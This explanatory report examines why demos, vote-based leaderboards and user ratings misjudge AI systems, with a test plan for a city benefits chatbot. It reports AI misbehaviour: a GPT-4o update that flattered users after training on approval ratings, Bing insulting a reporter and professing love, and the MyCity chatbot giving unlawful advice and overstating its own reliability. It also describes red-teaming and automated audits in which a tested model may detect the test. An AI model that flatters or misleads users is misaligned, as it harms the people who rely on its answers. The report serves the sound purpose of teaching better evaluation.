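On the bare problems, GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while the smaller model explained everything like a tutor, which suited beginners better. GPT-5.1 did far better with beginners once the prompt made clear who was asking, which real users' prompts often do and benchmark prompts don't. The two Qwen models in the study differed less in size, and personalising the prompts changed their results much less.

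These results also show a drawback of pooling. Across the four users, GPT-5.1 won an average of 26% of comparisons on the original prompts, but this average does not reflect any individual user's results. A developer who relied on it would have picked the wrong model.

There is only weak evidence that people would reverse their preferences in the same way. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the verdicts and agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on original prompts, but their results were inconclusive on personalised prompts, where the reversals occurred. GPT-5.1 was also one of the models being compared, and it both rewrote the prompts and served as a judge, although the pattern was mostly similar when another model did the rewriting. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges put style above factual accuracy and safety.

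### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Hiding the names, a form of blinding, stops people from voting for a brand.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a score R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

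P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For example, suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a gap of about 70 points. A's score is then about 141 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time (odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1), even if no one has compared the two directly.

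The prediction can fail if quality does not lie on a single scale. C might lose to B at writing poems but beat A at explaining tax rules, so its one score would depend on how many voters asked for poems. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) list two other assumptions, that the votes are an unbiased sample and that chains of comparisons link all the models. They found that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, which can weaken those links.

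More votes reduce random error much as the theory predicts. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces the text ranking for 16–22 November 2026. In that ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes and a margin of error of ±9 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes, about 16 times as many, and a margin of ±3.

### Length, formatting and tone

Laboratory experiments had found that people trust longer explanations more, and the same bias affects the votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the ranking, estimates the size of this effect. The researchers added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry calculation, including the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so that each model's score reflects how often it wins after allowing for its style.

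Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold type were all about 0.03 or less. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That advantage is modest in any one vote, but the models' scores were close enough that it moved some of them many places in the ranking. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

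Tone also affects the votes. In a later analysis of them, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, and lost narrowly even to very negative answers, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A benefits office would normally want the calm, factual tone that did poorly in these votes.

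Style doesn't explain most votes, however. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used models to identify traits such as friendliness and formality in real pairs of answers. These traits predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer the voter preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Statistically adjusting votes for answer length can take away credit that a model deserves, because a worked explanation may be both longer and better. The adjustment also can't correct for errors that voters didn't notice, such as a wrong deadline, because those errors didn't affect their votes.

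There is some evidence that raters let errors pass. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate scores on each quality made model judges better at catching factual errors, but did not significantly help crowd workers. Separate scores may not help the city either, because officials who can't recognise an error won't recognise it on a separate scale. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI companies, rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Someone without that commercial interest should repeat the check.

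The prompts are not representative of any particular job. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, about a third were classed as hard and 5.5% as expert in late 2025. The site now has separate rankings for fields such as law and government, which are closer to what a city needs, but those prompts still come from people who chose to visit the site.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

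Singh and colleagues argued that large AI companies were selecting whole models the way a salesperson selects good answers for a demo. They examined records of two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. A company could see how voters liked each variant and publish only the winner.

Part of the gain from choosing the highest score is luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In their simulations, picking the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

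Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Luck alone could produce a gain of that size. A margin of ±10 points means a standard error of about 5, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical entries should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or roughly 11 points.

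But new votes correct only the part of a variant's score that came from luck. If the variants really differ, a company that tests 27 of them also learns which one voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good ranking should help companies find their best model. That is true only to the extent that voters' taste is a good guide to quality, and a company could gain as many points by choosing the most cheerful variant as by choosing the best one. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to pick the winner and hide the rest.

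The Llama 4 release showed what that incentive can produce. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta released a different version for public download. Surge AI describes the ranked version answering "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. The ranked version fell in the ranking once Arena controlled for style and tone.

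Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the prompts and votes, which are useful training material. In their experiment, a training mix with 70% Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the test had only 500 prompts and used a model as the judge, so it doesn't show how human voters would judge the trained model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The lead researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the companies that Arena ranks pay it for private tests, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

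Arena has made its rules on switching models stricter. Under a policy updated in April 2026, companies that publish a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published.

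### The rankings in late 2026

By November 2026 the default text ranking included the style correction, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and GLM 5.3 was 30th with 1482. Under the formula, the leader would win only about 56% of votes between the two, excluding ties. A buyer who assumed that the 30th model was much worse than the first would badly misjudge how most users would experience the two in a chat.

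Rankings by votes and by tests can differ widely. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, compared Arena's vote-based ranking with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that combines standardised test results.

| Model | Rank by tests | Rank by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 24 |
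| Muse Wonder | 8 | 3 |

Both columns could be right. GPT-6 Astra may solve harder problems than most voters ask about but write answers they enjoy less. Arena's own rankings also differ from each other. Claude Fable 5.2 tied with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on points in the text ranking, but it came first by a wide margin in the agent ranking, which reflects how well models carry out users' tasks. A short chat may not show the difference between a good model and an excellent one.

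The city could reasonably use the votes to rule out models that people find unpleasant or confusing. A few hundred of its own scored questions would be much better evidence for choosing among the first 30.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on users' approval on a far larger scale, and released a model that was too flattering. It began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

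OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, from 2 May, explains the training, in which several reward signals rate a model's answers and highly rated answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

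None of the formal tests that could delay a release measured flattery, so the model's good results on them were little reassurance. The good user feedback came from a small trial that was unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped shape the model. Adding more users would only have made the approval look more certain.

The benefits chatbot could go wrong in the same way. A resident wrongly told that she qualifies will probably press thumbs-up, and one correctly told that she doesn't may press thumbs-down. If the vendor trained the chatbot on those ratings, it could learn to tell people they qualify even when they don't. The city would get more useful ratings by asking residents to rate the answer again after it had decided their claims.

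The only warning came from the informal "vibe checks". The testers who found the model slightly off did not explicitly identify flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Holding back the update would have meant relying on those impressions alone. OpenAI later said releasing it was the wrong decision and promised that such concerns could block a release even when the metrics look good. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers.

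That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that strange models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. If they feel that way about half of the good models, their unease is weak evidence against any particular one. The testers could also draw on long experience with earlier versions, which an executive trying a chatbot for ten minutes doesn't have.

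A company can take an impression like this seriously without treating it as conclusive. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, given the old and new versions the same 200 messages from users with bad plans, and counted how often each version encouraged the plans. It had researchers working on related problems, but it started adding tests for flattery to its release process only after it withdrew the update.

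## What happened when systems met real users

The flattering GPT-4o update is one of several cases in which an AI system seemed ready for release and then went wrong in public. These cases show kinds of failure that a demo can miss, but not how often demos mislead people, because reporters write about a chatbot that tells shopkeepers to break the law and rarely about one that works well. Published accounts also seldom record how much a demo influenced the decision to launch. In the three cases below, officials or executives praised the system or showed it off in public, but it is unclear whether a good conversation with it had persuaded them.

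### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, a real counterpart to the imaginary benefits chatbot, in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It used Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 city web pages. It is unclear how well the city tested the chatbot before launch. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the technology office gave auditors a one-page summary of its 2023 testing, with too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

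Officials were confident in the chatbot anyway. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, telling a panel in March 2024 that it had "garnered trust". Kim also said, "That can't happen to government," alluding to an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit.

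At the end of that month, The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, published the results of their own tests. The chatbot had told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. City rules forbid all of this, with rare exceptions for vouchers. When the reporters repeated a question that a tenants' lawyer had asked about withholding rent, they twice got answers very different from the one he had received.

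The reporters' test was also informal. It worked because they asked ordinary questions and checked the answers against the law. Before the launch, an employment lawyer could probably have found the problem in 15 minutes, so this case supports better-informed demos as well as more formal tests.

The city and its auditors never agreed on how often the chatbot was wrong. The technology office put accuracy above 95%, but the auditors objected that its calculation left out some of the questions people asked. Counting all of them gave accuracy rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. At about 1,100 questions a month, that would mean roughly 80 to 170 unsatisfactory answers.

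The auditors and the city also disagreed about users' opinions. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only 70 times. Fifty of those ratings were negative, so the auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The city reported about 2.25%, which is close to the 50 negative ratings divided by all the questions. Neither figure is an error rate. The city's method counts everyone who pressed no button as satisfied, and the people who pressed one may have been unusually annoyed.

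When the auditors tested the chatbot, small changes in wording could change its answers. It gave no useful answer about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors point out that this may hurt people who speak English as a second language more than others.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online in 2024 and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the answer was yes. The chatbot stayed in beta testing through more than two years of public use, and officials later told the auditors that they had no plans to change that.

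The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' findings and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money.

### The Los Angeles schools' assistant

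In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to guide pupils and parents through grades, assignments and school services. AllHere had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. The district introduced it more cautiously than many buyers would. About 1,000 pupils had tried it since January, and the district first opened it to 55,000 pupils at selected schools, Education Week reported.

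At the launch event, pupils typed in questions and received "rather boilerplate but potentially helpful answers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). The chatbot answered only questions it recognised and might reply to others with "Ask your teacher". The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told the audience, "We know it will succeed."

The district switched the chatbot off on 14 June, less than three months later, because AllHere had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff. By then the district had paid about $3 million. A former engineering director at AllHere also alleged that the chatbot had unnecessarily shared pupils' personal information with other companies. A district official said this would have broken the contract.

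AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud two months later. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and sources linked the search to the AllHere contract. He resigned in June. He has denied wrongdoing, and as of that month nobody had charged him with a crime, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*.

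To find out about AllHere's finances or where pupils' data went, a buyer has to read accounts and contracts and have an engineer inspect the system. Nobody could have learned about the company's finances by chatting with Ed, whatever they asked.

The case provides almost no evidence about whether Ed was any good. A district spokesperson refused to discuss its performance or say how many people had used it, according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024). Ed may have been a mediocre chatbot or a useful one that was never finished.

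### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft knew far more about testing than either city did, but its chatbot still surprised the company. When Microsoft presented its AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023, an executive asked Bing for the key points of a financial report by the clothing company Gap. Bing produced a tidy list and a comparison with a competitor. But it gave Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9% when the figure in the report was 3.9%, and it forecast sales growth when Gap expected a decline.

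Anyone could have checked these figures against the public report, but the mistakes became widely known only days later, when a researcher, Dmitri Brereton, published an analysis. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, contrasts this with the reception of Google's chatbot Bard, which made one false statement about a space telescope in its demo. Shares in Google's parent company fell 8% after Reuters reported the error. The two companies' demos had similar flaws, and the difference in reaction depended largely on who checked the answers and when.

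The demo was only a small part of what Microsoft knew about the new Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes several rounds of red-team testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft also built an automated test in which its specialists wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a model played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines adapted from those used by human experts.

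Within days of the launch, users reported behaviour that these tests had evidently not prepared the company for. Bing compared a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him (GBH, 2023).

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that Bing could become repetitive or take on an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that the model got confused about which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. It expected most users would never encounter this. The post also reported that 71% of ratings were a thumbs-up. Both statements may well have been true, because a fault that appears only in long, personal conversations hardly affects an average dominated by short searches.

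Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). That seems too strong, because a tester can ask 15 questions in a row. Microsoft had also been testing earlier versions of the chatbot with users in India. One of them had posted on a company forum that it called her "irrelevant and doomed", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). An executive first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Testing with real users had revealed the problem before launch, but the report apparently never reached the people who needed it.

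Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running but limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. It later raised both limits slightly, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The five-turn limit made every conversation about as short as a quick demo, the length at which Bing had behaved well.

### Medical advice for the public

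Field trials and experiments with ordinary users are better evidence of how systems usually perform than incidents are, because researchers choose what to measure before they know whether the result will be embarrassing.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these problems at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would and mostly used search engines and trusted websites.

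The researchers also gave the models the full descriptions and asked them the same questions directly. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition from a list that doctors had drawn up.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group was significantly better than the people with chatbots at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Without the control group, someone might have credited the chatbots with their users' correct answers.

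In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. On average, that was about 26 percentage points below 94.9%. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for what is missing, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

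The second loss arose because people had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

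In a demo, a doctor would probably type in a complete case and check the diagnosis, which is close to how the researchers tested the models alone. The doctor would see excellent answers about 95% of the time. But even with complete cases, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time, so a doctor who focused on diagnosis would also miss a weakness that matters more to a patient. The question asked at Bill Gates's house about the father with a sick child included no symptoms, whereas a real father would have to decide which ones to mention.

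Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without real users could have predicted the result. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people's results varied much more.

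The gap between models and users may be somewhat exaggerated. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may list more, giving it more chances to match the doctors' list. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

The 2024 models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, already named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much with that part of the task. Today's models are much better, and one might close much of the gap by asking better questions and committing to a clearer recommendation. Confirming that would require repeating the trial with people.

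### The same model in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o did better when its users were medical staff. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool based on the model at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. The tool checked clinicians' notes and decisions in the background during a visit and warned them when it detected a possible mistake, but the clinicians still made every decision.

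The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without the tool. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Every clinician who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care, so in this case users' impressions matched the measured results.

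These findings warrant some caution, partly because OpenAI took part in this research on its own model. Fewer errors also do not necessarily mean healthier patients, and the study found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover anyway, so detecting such a benefit would take a very large study.

Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had to decide what to tell GPT-4o and which of its suggestions to believe. In Nairobi, the tool read notes written by someone who knew which symptoms to record and could recognise a bad suggestion. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the difference in results comes from the users. A buyer can't conclude from either result that GPT-4o works or doesn't work in medicine, because each study measured a model, its users and how they worked together.

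Likewise, if caseworkers write the test questions for the invented city's benefits chatbot, the score will measure how well the chatbot works for caseworkers, but a resident may read a correct answer and still fill in the wrong form.

### AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. It is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils benefited most, so the average is a weaker guide to how the tutor affected struggling pupils.

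*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, possibly mainly because they seldom used the tutor. A school official who tried it for half an hour would have used it more than many pupils did, and could not have predicted from the quality of its explanations that pupils would seldom use it.

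Access to an AI tutor seems to have hurt students at an American university. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors and found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. This may be because students let the tutor do work they would have learned from, in which case very helpful answers could have made things worse, but grades alone cannot confirm this.

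The trials involved students of different ages and measured different things, so they don't establish that teacher-led use is what makes a tutor effective, although that is plausible. They do show that learning is hard to predict from a demo, since all three tutors might have explained fractions or essay structure well to a visiting official.

### Developers who felt faster

People who use a system every day have much more experience of it than someone who has seen a demo, but they can still misjudge what it does for them. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task.

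The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer on average when they could use AI.

The 19% slowdown that people still quote was measured with tools that are now old. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The table shows how the developers' working time changed when they could use AI. Negative numbers mean they were faster.

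| Trial | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not prove that the developers had become faster. METR thinks they probably had, and by more than the estimates suggest, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

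METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. In a later summary, METR (2026) concluded that recent models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Such experiments get harder to run as a tool improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

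Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in 2025.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how far to discount such answers. Developers believed they needed 80 minutes for a 100-minute task, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. They actually needed 119 minutes, which made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, a reported threefold speed-up would really be about twofold, which is still large. Nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same, and the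 people in the survey were not doing the same tasks as the developers in the trial.

Users' ratings can also be too harsh. Most ratings of the MyCity chatbot were negative, but even the auditors' recalculation put its accuracy at about 85% or higher, though they did not fully trust the city records they used.

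## How structured testing before deployment works and where it fails

New York's technology office gave its auditors one page on how it had tested MyCity. The hypothetical city could do much better with a plan of a few pages, written before anyone sees a result. The plan should set out which questions the benefits chatbot will get, how caseworkers will score the answers and what would stop the launch.

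### A test plan for the benefits chatbot

Informal probing is a good way to start. For a few days, officials, caseworkers and some residents try to make the chatbot fail. Sample size doesn't matter yet, because they only want to find out what kinds of mistake it makes. Suppose a caseworker notices that the chatbot ignores a second job if the resident mentions it late in a long message. She repeats the question to see whether the mistake was a fluke. She then writes down the correct answer, adds a few variations of the question and puts them all in a fixed set of tests that every later version has to pass.

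This set can't show how often the chatbot fails, because people chose its questions for having caused failures. Williams and colleagues found that the prompts OpenAI had kept for the same reason were also a poor guide to failure rates. To estimate a failure rate, the city needs a second set of questions drawn at random.

The city first has to define the task, the users and the harms. Suppose the chatbot explains three benefits but does not decide claims, and its users include people with little English and relatives writing on someone's behalf. The city could call an error serious if it would lead an eligible person not to claim, make someone miss a deadline or leave them with money to repay. Wrong opening hours would count as a minor error, and the city would allow more of those. If the city left these definitions until after the test, officials who liked the chatbot could classify an inconvenient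 mistake as minor.

The test questions should come from the helpline's emails and calls. Staff remove names but don't correct misspellings or fill in missing facts. People who never contact the helpline, perhaps because they speak little English, won't be in its records, so the city should also collect questions at libraries and advice centres.

Small groups need their own samples. If 5% of residents have irregular earnings, a random sample of 315 questions will include only about 16 from them. Even if all 16 answers were correct, the test would not rule out an error rate of 17% for that group. The city could draw another 150 questions from people with irregular earnings and set a separate pass mark for that group.

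### The pass mark and the sample size

Suppose the city wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of answers contain a serious error. By the same reasoning as for a clean run in a demo, that takes 149 cases with no serious error. If the city allows up to k errors, it needs the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(n−i), summed over i = 0 to k,

is no more than 0.05. The sum is the chance that a chatbot with an error rate of exactly 2% would pass.

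| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |

A very good chatbot, with one serious error in 200 answers, would fail the shortest test more often than it would pass. Allowing two errors in about 315 cases requires more testing but fails fewer good systems. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would still usually fail, although it meets the city's standard, because 315 cases are too few to distinguish 1% from 2% reliably.

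The city has to choose a row before the test. If it planned to stop after 149 cases with no errors and otherwise continue to 313, a chatbot with a 2% error rate would have about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Allowing unlimited retries would raise the chance further. A vendor that submitted the same chatbot ten times, with new questions each time, would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

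The plan should also specify a comparison between the chatbot and the helpline. Callers posing as residents could put the same 315 questions to the helpline. The two services can be told apart only by the questions on which exactly one of them makes a serious error. Suppose the helpline alone makes a serious error on ten questions and the chatbot alone on two. If the services were equally good, each of those 12 errors would be equally likely to come from either one, and a result at least this favourable to the chatbot would occur about 2% of the time.

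### Scoring, repeats and reporting

The phone calls and the chatbot's replies look nothing alike, so to keep the scoring blind, someone first has to reduce both to plain lists of what the resident learned. If two caseworkers then separately score all 630 answers using the scoring guide, at five minutes per answer, the work will take about 105 hours in total.

The city can also test the scorers by planting answers with serious errors among the rest. If the scorers miss one planted error in ten, the city should assume they miss real errors at the same rate and increase the sample from about 315 cases to about 350.

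A structured test should run every question several times in new conversations to see how consistent the answers are. However, repeats add little to the effective sample size. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.8, five runs provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent cases. The test plan can count the first run towards the pass mark and use the others to measure consistency.

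A suitable report would be "two serious errors in 315 answers (0.6%), with a true rate probably below 2%". It should also give the results for each group and the exact version of the chatbot. Calling the chatbot "99.4% accurate" would leave out the uncertainty and the minor errors.

### Pilots and staged release

Even if a chatbot answers correctly, residents may misread its answers or leave out relevant facts, as participants did in the British trial of medical advice. In a pilot, the city could give volunteers a description of a household and randomly assign them to use either the chatbot or the existing website and helpline. Caseworkers would then check the claim forms the volunteers fill in. If 70% of forms are correct with the existing services and 80% with the chatbot, the city would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

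After that, the city can open the chatbot to 1% of residents, then 10%, then everyone, with rules at each stage for when to stop. For example, caseworkers might check 300 random conversations and halt the release if they find serious errors in five or more. That rule would stop a chatbot that makes serious errors in 4% of conversations about 99% of the time, and one that makes them in 0.5% only about 2% of the time. Some failures should stop the release even if they happen only once, such as the chatbot revealing one resident's details to another. The city should decide in advance who can switch the chatbot off, because someone who needs a committee's permission may be too slow. When the vendor changes the model, the city should repeat the test on the new version.

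### Failures too rare to count

The same method cannot rule out rare disasters. To show that the chatbot reveals private records in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, the city would need about 300,000 conversations without a leak. One caseworker, spending five minutes on each, would need roughly 14 years to check them.

A model could check the conversations much faster than people could, and Williams and colleagues used one to grade conversations in their study of about 1.3 million. But if the grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of about 300,000 harmless conversations, people would have 300 false alarms to read. They also wouldn't know how many leaks the grader had missed.

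Limits on what the system can do are usually better evidence. If the chatbot has no access to residents' records, it can't reveal them, however someone words the request. If it can't close a claim, and a caseworker reviews every refusal, a wrong answer is less likely to leave a family without income. The city still has to verify these limits. An engineer should try to reach the records directly through the chatbot's account, since asking the chatbot whether it has access proves very little. These limits can't prevent harm from what the chatbot says, such as a cruel reply to someone in despair.

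### Other kinds of testing

Benchmarks are the cheapest method, and they are useful for drawing up a shortlist or checking whether a new version is worse than the last. The city's 315 questions are in effect a small private benchmark, and they are a better guide to how well a system handles the city's benefit rules than a public benchmark on law or medicine would be.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, experts try to make a system do the worst things it can, such as revealing its instructions, insulting a resident or explaining how to hide income. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and how long they tried, so the city should record both.

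AI models can do some of this testing. With Petri, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether the system will help a user deceive an official. An auditor model then plays the user for many turns, inventing documents and tool results as needed, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for problems such as deception or flattery, and people can read the worst ones.

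Automated audits can cover hundreds of long conversations, where faults like Bing's are more likely to appear than in a few short questions. They don't measure how often real users would see a failure, because the rate an audit finds also depends on how closely the auditor behaves like those users. The judge can miss problems, and the model under test may detect that a situation is invented.

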